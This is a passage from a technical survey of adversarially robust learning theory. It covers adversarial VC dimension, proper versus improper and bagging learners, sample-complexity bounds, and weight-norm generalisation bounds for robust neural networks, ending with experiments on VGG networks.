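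An adversary can also make D̃ smaller. If it can move inputs without limit along a k-dimensional subspace, for instance by overwriting k features, D̃ falls to d + 1 − k. A more extreme case is the class of all classifiers on strings of n ≥ 2 bits, which has dimension 2ⁿ without an adversary. If the adversary can flip up to n − 1 bits, only constant classifiers and those with a single exceptional string are ever robustly correct, so D̃ is 2. If it can flip all n bits, D̃ is 1.

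### Hidden weak points

For other classes, D̃ can be far larger than D. Cullina and colleagues give an example on the grid of points with d integer coordinates. Each classifier outputs +1 at one grid point, its special point, and −1 everywhere else. No classifier outputs +1 at two points, so D = 1. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to 1. Take d examples with label −1, where the i-th example has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in all the others. A classifier whose special point has only coordinates 0 and 1 makes a robust error on example i exactly when the i-th coordinate of that point is 0. These 2^d special points produce all 2^d error patterns, so D̃ is at least d.

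*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a more general construction. Take m examples with label +1 and disjoint perturbation sets. For every subset of the examples, create a classifier that outputs −1 at one new point in the perturbation set of each example in the subset, and +1 everywhere else. With three examples, there are eight classifiers and twelve such points. All 2^m error patterns occur, so D̃ is at least m, but D is at most 1 because no two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

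A half-space that makes a robust error on an example misclassifies a whole region at the edge of the ball. Each classifier here is instead wrong at its own isolated point, and its labels on any fixed list of other inputs give no information about that point.

### Finitely many perturbations

A short count bounds D̃ if every perturbation set has at most k points. The perturbation sets of m examples contain at most km inputs, and the labels of these inputs determine all the robust errors. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers in H can label them in at most (ekm/D)^D ways. If all 2^m error patterns occur, then

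2^m ≤ (ekm/D)^D,

which limits m to the order of D log k. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives this argument with the slightly looser result D log(Dk).

For D = 10 and k = 1,000, the inequality allows at most 153 examples. Raising k to a million raises the limit only to 260. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2018) gave an earlier bound with a factor of k log k in the sample size.

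The logarithm in the bound on D̃ is necessary. In the construction with hidden points, each example has 2^(m−1) hidden points, so k = 2^(m−1) + 1 perturbations per example are enough to make D̃ at least m = 1 + log₂(k − 1), even though D is 1.

### Proper and improper learners

A learner is proper if it always returns a classifier from H. In ordinary learning, proper learners succeed whenever D is finite. Montasser and colleagues show that this guarantee does not hold under attack.

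From the construction with hidden points on 3m examples, we keep only the classifiers that make robust errors on exactly m of them. The data are drawn uniformly from 2m of the examples, and the learner is not told which. Some classifier in the class makes no robust error on these 2m. A proper learner sees at most m of them and must return a classifier from the class, which makes robust errors on m of the 3m examples. Even if all m errors fall on examples it has not seen, on average at least half of them fall on examples that the data can produce. The expected robust error rate is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however large the sample.

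An improper learner can avoid the problem. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the example outputs +1 everywhere, because only one classifier is wrong at each hidden point. The vote does not belong to the class, but it makes no robust errors.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner trains classifiers on small subsets of the sample, using boosting to repeatedly give more weight to inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. It then combines the classifiers into a vote that is correct on every perturbation of every training example. Relatively few training examples determine the vote, which limits how much it can overfit.

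In the realisable case, where some classifier in H has a robust error rate of zero, this learner needs on the order of D·D*/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension D* can be as large as 2^(D+1) − 1. The bound depends on D* because the proof groups the perturbed training inputs by the labels that the trained classifiers give them, much as sign patterns group examples by the states of the neurons.

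*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that proper learning works when both H and its margin class have finite VC dimension. The margin class contains, for each classifier, the set of inputs whose perturbation sets include points that the classifier labels differently. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practically interesting class of neural networks requires improper learning.

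### One label for a whole perturbation set

U-shattering is a stricter form of shattering. The class H U-shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of them, some classifier in H gives each point's label to its entire perturbation set. The VC_U dimension is the size of the largest set that H U-shatters. It is at most D, because each perturbation set in this theory normally contains the original point.

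For half-spaces through the origin, with Euclidean balls of radius ε as the perturbation sets, U-shattering is fat shattering at margin ε. If all points have norm at most B, the VC_U dimension is at most (B/ε)². It falls as ε grows, whereas D̃ remains d for these half-spaces. Awasthi and colleagues hoped that the number of shattered neurons would also fall as ε grows.

However, a small VC_U dimension does not guarantee that learning is possible. Montasser and colleagues show this with infinitely many pairs of balls, where the two balls in each pair touch at a single point. All classifiers output +1 on the rest of the first ball and −1 on the rest of the second. They differ only at the touching points, where every combination of labels occurs. No ball can have both labels, so the VC_U dimension is 0. But a learner cannot determine which label a pair's touching point needs until it has seen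 an example from that pair, and no finite sample covers enough pairs for every distribution.

When unlabelled data are plentiful, the VC_U dimension determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many labelled examples a learner needs in the realisable case. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) cite this 2022 result in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*.

### When learning is possible

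A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If H contains every classifier on an infinite domain and the adversary may move any input anywhere, only the two constant classifiers can be robust. One labelled example is then enough to choose between them, even though H has infinite VC dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. They define it through a graph whose vertices are all the datasets of a given size on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets that differ in only one example, if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. Any label a learner gives to an input in the overlap is wrong for one of the two datasets. The dimension measures how often such conflicts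 are unavoidable.

This graph can be infinite, so the dimension is hard to compute. The problem has a simpler answer in the online version, where examples arrive one at a time and an opponent also chooses the clean inputs and their labels. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives a dimension for this version that resembles the Littlestone dimension, the standard measure for online learning without perturbations.

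### Learning with tolerance

Until 2026, the best general bound on the sample size was exponential in D. One way to reduce it was to relax the goal. In learning with tolerance, the adversary has budget ε, but the learner only has to do about as well as the best classifier in H does against an adversary with a slightly larger budget, (1 + γ)ε.

Ashtiani and colleagues give a simple learner for the realisable case. It finds a classifier with no robust errors on the sample for the larger budget. It then gives each new input the label that this classifier assigns to the majority of the ball of radius γε around it.

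If the smoothed classifier is wrong at a perturbed input, the original one is wrong on at least half of the small ball around it. That ball lies inside the larger perturbation ball and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^d of its volume. A finite set of test points in each large ball is enough to detect every error region of that size. The count for finitely many perturbations then applies, with log k of order log D + d log(1 + 1/γ). Up to further logarithmic factors, the learner needs

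( D·(log D + d log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ) / α

examples. The test points appear only in the proof. The smoothed classifier is usually not in H, and some step outside H is unavoidable: Ashtiani and colleagues prove that proper learning can still fail with tolerance, even for Euclidean balls and D = 1.

### The optimal sample size

Two papers from August and September 2026 removed both the exponential factor and the need for tolerance. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that in the realisable case

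(D + log(1/δ)) / α

examples suffice, up to a constant factor, for every choice of perturbation sets. Ordinary learning without an adversary needs the same number. Both learners use bagging: they run robust empirical risk minimisation on many random parts of the sample and take a majority vote.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a counting argument. Their learner trains a classifier on every subset of the m training examples. We leave out each example in turn and take the vote of the classifiers trained without it. We write q for the number of left-out examples on which this vote makes a robust error. For each of these q examples, we fix one perturbed input at which the vote is wrong and call it the witness.

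At least half of the classifiers trained without a given example are wrong at its witness. These wrong classifiers make up at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers, so a classifier is wrong at an average of at least q/4 witnesses. Therefore, at least 1/16 of all the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more witnesses.

Since the witnesses are fixed, Sauer's lemma limits the classifiers to (eq/D)^D error patterns on them when q > D. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/D)^D) subsets. But a classifier trained on an example is correct at its witness. All the subsets that produce this pattern thus leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two numbers gives

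2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/D)^D,

which forces q ≤ 60D.

A new example is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 examples in a sample, so the expected robust error rate after m examples is at most 60D/(m + 1). For D = 10, this upper limit falls to 1% after about 60,000 examples. A further averaging step gives the bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

The vote makes the witnesses possible. The adversary can defeat one classifier with a point where only that classifier is wrong, but to defeat a vote it needs a single point where at least half of the votes are wrong. In the earlier construction, only one classifier is wrong at each hidden point, so such a point defeats the vote only if that classifier casts at least half of the votes.

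The table compares the leading terms of the sample sizes in the realisable case. It leaves out the factor 1/α, constants and minor logarithms. The last column uses D = 10, k = 1,000, d = 784 and γ = 0.1.

| Setting and learner | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At most k perturbations, one robust minimiser | D log k | 69 |
| Any perturbations, boosted vote (2019) | D·D* | up to 20,470 |
| Balls with tolerance γ, smoothing (2025) | D(log D + d log(1 + 1/γ)) | about 18,800 |
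| Any perturbations, bagging (2026) | D | 10 |

In the agnostic case, where every classifier in H may make robust errors, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/α² examples suffice, again as in ordinary learning. Montasser's bound for this case has extra logarithmic factors.

Training can still take a lot of computation. Montasser shows that a vote of about D* + log(1/δ) classifiers is enough, but that a learner that can use H only through robust empirical risk minimisation can fail if it makes fewer than D* training runs, however many examples it has. For some classes with D = 10, such a learner needs at least 2,047 runs.

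The worst-case sample size is therefore known up to constants. Learning a particular class against a particular adversary may take far fewer examples, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list finding an exact formula for that number as an open problem.

### Why these counts do not bound sign patterns

Neither Π_S(W) nor D̃ bounds the other. Π_S(W) depends on varying the examples for one network, whereas D̃ depends on varying the classifiers for fixed examples. A class with a single network has D̃ = 0, yet that network may have a different sign pattern for every example. A single neuron has at most three sign patterns, but the half-spaces through the origin that such neurons define have VC dimension d.

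The proofs do not carry over either. Hanneke and Shaeiri fix the perturbed inputs first and then let the classifiers vary. In Theorem 10 of Awasthi and colleagues, each network has its own perturbed inputs, and the theorem requires the states of all the network's neurons on those inputs, not just whether the output has the right sign.

For one network, we can fix the perturbed inputs and count the patterns on them. Each of the n neurons is zero on a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the input space into at most about n^(d−1) regions for fixed d. Each perturbed input lies in one of these regions or on a boundary. This bounds Π_S(W) for any budget, but the exponent depends on the input dimension, a dependence that the proposed bound n^(O(1/ε²)) was meant to avoid.

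The results of 2026 apply to ReLU networks without any count of sign patterns. The network class with d = 10 and n = 50 has a VC dimension of at most about 10,470. If some network in the class makes no robust errors on the data, the expected robust error rate of the vote is at most 60 · 10,470/(m + 1), which falls to 10% at about 6.3 million examples. This bound does not depend on the budget or the norm. But each training run must find a network with no robust errors on its part of the sample, which is computationally hard in general. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it does not bound the robust generalisation gap of any single network.

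## Bounds for robust networks that do not count patterns

The 2026 results on bagging bound the robust error of a vote. For a single network, most papers bound the robust generalisation gap by bounding the adversarial Rademacher complexity in terms of the sizes of the weight matrices, without using sign patterns. The difficulty is always that the worst-case margin contains a minimum over perturbed inputs, and the papers differ mainly in how they remove this minimum. Below, l is the number of weight matrices, so l = 2 for a network with one hidden layer.

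### Surrogate losses

The earliest papers replaced a network's adversarial loss with one that is easier to analyse. In *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, Khim and Loh let the adversary choose a separate perturbation for every path through the network. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each then has four perturbed inputs instead of one. They call this the tree transform because the paths form a tree when drawn side by side.

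With one hidden layer, the adversary attacks each neuron separately, and the margin becomes

Σ y·u_j (w_j·x − sgn(y·u_j)·ε‖w_j‖_r*)₊.

In the earlier example of two orthonormal neurons, this formula gives the total of 18 that no single perturbation can reach.

The formula makes the complexity easy to bound. Since ‖u‖₁ ≤ Λ, a network can agree with the random signs at most Λ times as well as the best single neuron. For p = r = 2, allowing for both signs of the output weight, the complexity of the transformed class is at most

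2ΛW(B + ε/2) / √m,

whatever the number of neurons or input dimensions. Khim and Loh's own bound covers deep networks. It also has no explicit factor for the width, and it grows only like √l with depth, although it contains the product of the largest absolute row sums of the later weight matrices.

However, a small complexity for the surrogate does not imply a small robust gap. The surrogate bound has the form

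R̃(f) ≤ average surrogate loss on the training sample + complexity and confidence terms.

Subtracting the adversarial training loss from both sides gives the robust gap on the left, but leaves the difference between the surrogate and adversarial training losses on the right. More data does not shrink that difference.

For example, suppose a network has 100 orthonormal neurons with output weights of 1/100, and a positive example gives each neuron an input of 0.9. With ε = 1, the worst single perturbation lowers every input by 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.8. A separate perturbation for each neuron can turn them all off, which reduces the margin to 0. With ρ = 0.5, the adversarial loss is therefore 0 and the surrogate loss is 1. If all the training examples are like this one, the surrogate bound is vacuous for any sample size. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) add in *On the Generalization Analysis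 of Adversarial Learning* that the tree transform's looseness grows exponentially with depth.

Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate for networks with one hidden layer and r = ∞. The adversary's gain is at most the maximum of a quadratic form over vectors with entries ±1. Replacing these vectors with certain positive semidefinite matrices gives a larger maximum, which a semidefinite programme can compute efficiently. In the resulting bound, the term in ε is proportional to εb₁b₂/√m, where b₁ is the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and b₂ is the sum of the Euclidean norms of the output weight vectors. This term has no explicit factor for the input dimension.

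The same paper proves that such a factor is unavoidable for the true adversarial loss if one limits only the spectral norms. The adversarial complexity is then at least proportional to ε√(d/m). The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The factor √d converts a per-pixel limit into a Euclidean distance. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so changing each by up to 8/255 can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74.

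Gao and Wang (2021) proposed replacing the adversarial loss with the loss on an input perturbed by a one-step gradient attack. Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that the resulting bound assumes the gradient of the loss always has norm at least some κ > 0, and that the bound goes to infinity as κ goes to 0. This surrogate loss can also be smaller than the adversarial loss, because one step may miss the worst perturbation.

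### A sample that moves with the network

Without an adversary, proofs for deep networks usually work one layer at a time. One method "peels off" the last weight matrix. If its norm is at most M_l, the complexity of ReLU networks with l matrices is at most 2M_l times that of networks with l − 1 matrices on the same sample. Repeating this step leaves a linear class, whose complexity has a simple bound.

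Xiao and colleagues explain why peeling fails under attack. The adversary chooses perturbed inputs that are worst for the full network. After peeling, the proof has to evaluate the shorter network at those same inputs, which are generally not the worst ones for it. The remaining quantity is therefore not the adversarial complexity of the shorter class, so the step cannot be repeated. The same problem arose with subsets of neurons in the lemmas on adversarial shattering.

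Covering arguments must allow for similar networks having different worst inputs, as in the proof of Theorem 7. Deep networks add another difficulty, because the usual proof covers each layer's outputs while holding the outputs of the layer below fixed. Under attack, the lower layer's outputs depend on the weights above it, since the adversary chooses the input based on the whole network.

### Intermediate adversarial examples

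The proof of Theorem 7 compared two networks at the perturbed input that maximises the loss of the network with the higher worst-case loss. At this input, the two networks' losses differ by at least as much as their worst-case losses do. Xiao and colleagues call this input an intermediate adversarial example and extend the argument to deep networks.

For example, suppose two linear functions have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is (5, 5), the label is positive and ε = 1. The first function's worst-case output is 4, at the perturbed input (4, 5), and the second's is 6, at (4.2, 4.4). The first function has the smaller margin, so the intermediate example is (4, 5). The outputs there are 4 and 6.2, which differ by 2.2, more than the difference of 2 between the worst-case outputs.

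Once a pair of networks has a common input, one can replace the weight matrices of one network by those of the other, one at a time. Suppose that the activations are ReLUs, that the attack is Euclidean, and that the j-th matrices have Frobenius norms of at most M_j and differ by at most δ_j. (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) Replacing the j-th matrix then changes the output by at most

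(B + ε) · δ_j · (the product of all M_k with k ≠ j).

This estimate uses only the length of the intermediate example, not its position. It is therefore enough to cover each set of weight matrices separately, without reference to the data. For a matrix with h_j rows and h_(j−1) columns, the logarithm of the size of the cover is at most h_j·h_(j−1)·log(3M_j/δ_j). Combining covers of many different precisions gives

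ℜ_S ≤ O( (B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √m ).

Here h is the largest width of any layer, including the input layer, so h is at least the input dimension d. The formula holds for 1-Lipschitz losses and attacks with r ≤ 2. For r > 2 it has a further factor of d^(1/2 − 1/r), which is √d for per-pixel attacks. The method also works for more than two classes, with the number of classes entering the bound as the width of the last layer.

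The explicit version has the factor 24·√(Σ h_j·h_(j−1)·log(3l)), although the last step of the proof gives a constant of about 26 rather than 24. With 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, the factor is about 10,600, so the bound improves on the trivial one only with more than about 112 million examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to (B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_l/√m for a suitable dataset, with the identity as the activation function. Any general bound of this kind must therefore depend on both the budget and the product of norms. It is an open question whether it also needs the factor h√(l log l).

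### Covering the perturbations

Mustafa and colleagues cover the set of perturbations as well as the set of networks. They assume that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the perturbation, so a fine enough finite grid can replace the ball of allowed perturbations with little effect on the worst-case loss. Adding every grid perturbation to every training example produces a much larger sample. Ordinary covering bounds apply to this sample because the loss on each of its examples no longer involves a maximum over perturbations.

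The grid is enormous, but the generalisation bound depends on its size only through the square root of the logarithm. Approximating a ball in 784 dimensions to within a tenth of its radius needs at most 30⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10¹¹⁵⁸, and the square root of the natural logarithm of that number is 52. In d dimensions this square root grows like √d, much as the bound for finitely many perturbations grew with log k.

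This √d can come from the method alone. For linear classifiers under a Euclidean attack, the exact formula for the worst-case margin gives a bound without √d when p = 2, but the bound of Mustafa and colleagues still includes this factor because of the grid. The advantage of their method is that it also covers attacks that do more than add a small vector to the input, such as rotating an image. A rotation can change individual pixels by their full range, but it has only one parameter, so its grid is small. If the perturbations lie in a set of dimension d′ < d, the factor falls to √d′.

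For deep networks, the bound is proportional to the largest norm of a perturbed input, which depends on the budget. The budget also appears inside the logarithm of the grid size. Xiao and colleagues calculate in *Bridging the Gap* that the logarithmic factor is at least of order √(ld), in addition to the bound's factors for depth and weight norms.

### Matching the bounds for ordinary networks

*Bridging the Gap* aims for a bound no worse than the ordinary one apart from the size of the perturbed inputs. It builds on a 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which is proved using Maurey's sparsification lemma and depends on the width only through logarithms and the weight norms.

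Suppose that the absolute values of the entries of a matrix W with h rows and d columns add up to at most a. Then W is a weighted average of matrices that each have one non-zero entry, equal to a or −a. If we draw k of these matrices independently, with the weights as probabilities, the expected squared Frobenius distance between their average and W is at most a²/k. At least one such average is therefore that close to W, and there are at most (2dh)^k of them. The logarithm of this bound is k·log(2dh), which for fixed k grows only logarithmically with the width h and the dimension d.

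For a 100 × 100 matrix with a = 10 and a distance of 1, the lemma requires k = 100 and gives a cover whose size has logarithm 990. For a cover of the whole ball of matrices with Frobenius norm at most 10, the logarithm is 34,000, because that cover treats all 10,000 entries as free parameters.

In the usual proof, the cover depends on the inputs to the layer, which is a problem when the adversary chooses them. Xiao and colleagues introduce a uniform cover, a single finite set of matrices that gives a good approximation of WX for every possible perturbed input matrix X. Their definition still lets the choice of approximating matrix depend on X. The proof needs one matrix that works for every X, because the intermediate example depends on the approximating network and so changes with the choice of matrix. The averages in Maurey's lemma approximate W in Frobenius norm, so the same average works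 for all inputs of bounded length, and the size of the cover stays the same.

For ReLU networks and a 1-Lipschitz loss, the robust gap is then, up to logarithmic factors and a confidence term, at most of order

(B̃/√m) · s₁s₂⋯s_l · ( Σ (a_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here s_i bounds the spectral norm of the i-th matrix, a_i bounds the sum of its absolute entries, and B̃ is the largest Euclidean norm of a perturbed input. For an attack in the r-norm, B̃ is at most B + max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/r))·ε. Replacing B̃ with B gives the first version of the 2017 bound.

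These bounds can still depend on width through the norms of the weight matrices. The h × h identity matrix has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm √h and entries whose absolute values sum to h. With five such layers and h = 100, the 2024 formula gives about 1,100 before its logarithmic factors. The 2026 formula gives 28 million, mostly because it multiplies five Frobenius norms of 10. The 2026 bound has a better explicit dependence on depth but can be far worse for ordinary weight matrices.

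*Bridging the Gap* classes Theorem 7 of Awasthi and colleagues among the bounds that are looser than their ordinary counterparts, because of its factor √(d(n+1)). It describes their Theorem 10 as independent of both width and depth, though independence from depth means little for networks with a single hidden layer. It also describes Theorem 10 as restricted to "special weights", although only the lemma meant to control the count needs such a restriction.

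### Bounds that depend on the trained network

PAC-Bayesian bounds concern a network with random weights. One fixes a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and afterwards chooses a distribution Q centred on the trained weights. For any loss between 0 and 1, including an adversarial one, the robust gap averaged over Q is at most

√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation τ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2τ². More noise therefore lowers the bound, but a guarantee for the trained network itself also requires that the noise barely changes its worst-case margins. Comparing the noisy and the trained network at one perturbed input again avoids a formula for the attack. Farnia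 and colleagues (2018) and Xiao and colleagues (2023) extended an earlier PAC-Bayesian bound for ordinary networks to adversarial training. Both Yin and colleagues and Mustafa and colleagues object that the 2018 version assumes the learner knows the attack algorithm. *Bridging the Gap* considers such bounds less tight than those from Rademacher complexity.

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. Xiao et al. (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, apply it to stochastic gradient descent. Their results suggest that, when the number of training steps T is large, robust test accuracy falls with ε at a rate between ε√T and εT, up to constants. In their theory, stopping early makes training more stable, which fits Rice and colleagues' finding that robust test error rises late in training.

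### A class whose complexity does not rise with the budget

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies all functions with values between −1 and 1 whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For squared loss and a Euclidean attack, its upper bound on the complexity of the adversarial loss class does not contain ε.

This holds because the class is closed under the attack. For any f in the class, let g(x) be the largest value of f within distance ε of x. Moving x moves the ball around it by the same distance, so g changes by at most L times that distance. Therefore g is also in the class, and the same argument applies to the smallest value. The adversarial loss at x is the larger of the squared errors of these two functions, so its complexity is at most twice that of the ordinary squared loss, for any ε. The class of linear functions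 through the origin is not closed in this way, because the attack adds a term ε‖w‖₂ that is constant in x but depends on the weights.

Any network with outputs between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L belongs to the larger class, so the same upper bound applies to it. But for d ≥ 3 the bound shrinks only as m^(−1/d). Even with ten input dimensions, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data.

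The paper connects this result with the law of robustness, according to which a function that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level must be steep. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded set, earlier work showed that L must be at least of order m^(1/d). More and colleagues start from a lower bound on the robust gap. If the labels have noise variance σ² and the mean squared error on the unperturbed training data is e, the gap is at least

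σ² − (√e + Lε)².

For σ = 0.5, e = 0.09 and L = 1, the lower bound is 0.16 without an attack, 0.09 for ε = 0.1, and zero for ε = 0.2. It falls because it allows for a higher training loss under attack.

From this they derive a lower bound on L for functions with small robust loss, and they report that its order changes with the perturbation radius ε. The bound weakens as ε grows. However, it assumes a close fit to the training data on unperturbed inputs, so the earlier requirement of order m^(1/d) still applies. The bound depends on ε because they prove it through the robust gap.

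### The bounds compared

The table lists only explicit factors. Every bound except the last also contains weight norms, which differ between rows and may grow with width or depth.

| Bound | Loss and networks | Budget | Width | Depth | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, Theorem 7 | Adversarial, one hidden layer | B + ε | √n | – | √d |
| Awasthi and colleagues, Theorem 10 | Adversarial, one hidden layer | B + ε, and the counts | Through the counts | – | Through the counts and D |
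| Khim and Loh, tree transform | Surrogate, any depth | Linear in ε | None | √l | None |
| Yin and colleagues | Surrogate, one hidden layer | Linear in ε | Logarithmic | – | Logarithmic |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Adversarial, any depth | B̃, and a logarithm | Logarithmic | l² | √d |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | Adversarial, any depth | B̃ | Logarithmic | l^(3/2) | Logarithmic, and through B̃ |
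| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Adversarial, any depth | B + ε | h | √(l log l) | Through h ≥ d |
| More and colleagues | Adversarial squared loss, all bounded L-Lipschitz functions | None | None | None | m^(−1/d) in place of 1/√m |

In the bounds based on weight norms, a larger budget ε can only loosen the bound. The effect is often small. For B = 1, doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 raises B + ε by 9%. Awasthi and colleagues hoped that a larger budget would also help to tighten the bound, because their proposed bound on the number of patterns has an exponent of order 1/ε², which doubling ε would cut to a quarter. No other upper bound in the table contains a quantity that falls as ε grows.

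### Weight norms and the robust gap in experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested whether weight norms correlate with the robust gap. They trained 88 VGG convolutional networks, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 10,000 to 50,000 training images. For adversarial training they used PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, and they tested with 40 steps. For each network they divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the 5th percentile of the margins on the training examples.

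This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The generalisation gaps of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Training | Gap on unperturbed images | Gap on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45 points | 0 (100% error on both sets) |
| Adversarial | 26.34 points | 58.90 points |

According to the paper, the larger weight norms explain the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points, and the other factors in the bounds explain the further rise to 58.90. These factors are B√l for the ordinary gap and (B + ε)h√(l log l) for the robust gap. The perturbation budget ε accounts for little of the further rise. For an image with Euclidean norm 30, a perturbation of length 1.74 raises the norm by at most 6%, whereas the measured gap more than doubles. Most of the difference between the two formulas comes from the width factor h, which is absent from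 the lower bound and may be an artefact of the proof.

The bounds are also far too large to predict any gap. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds exceed 10⁹ for these networks, while a gap cannot exceed 1. The experiments can therefore provide evidence that norms correlate with gaps, but not that the bound is the right size.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, allows a more direct test. Adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks had smaller norms and smaller robust gaps with weight decay than without it. For VGG-16, weight decays from 0.001 to 0.009 were tested, and the gap was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007. The smallest observed norm was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, still above the 1.90 × 10¹² of ordinary training.

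However, the training error rose with the weight decay. At weight decays of 0.006 and above, more than 5% of the perturbed training images had negative margins, and at 0.009 the error on both training and test images was 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Part of the smaller gap at high weight decay therefore comes from a worse fit to the training images rather than better robustness on new ones.
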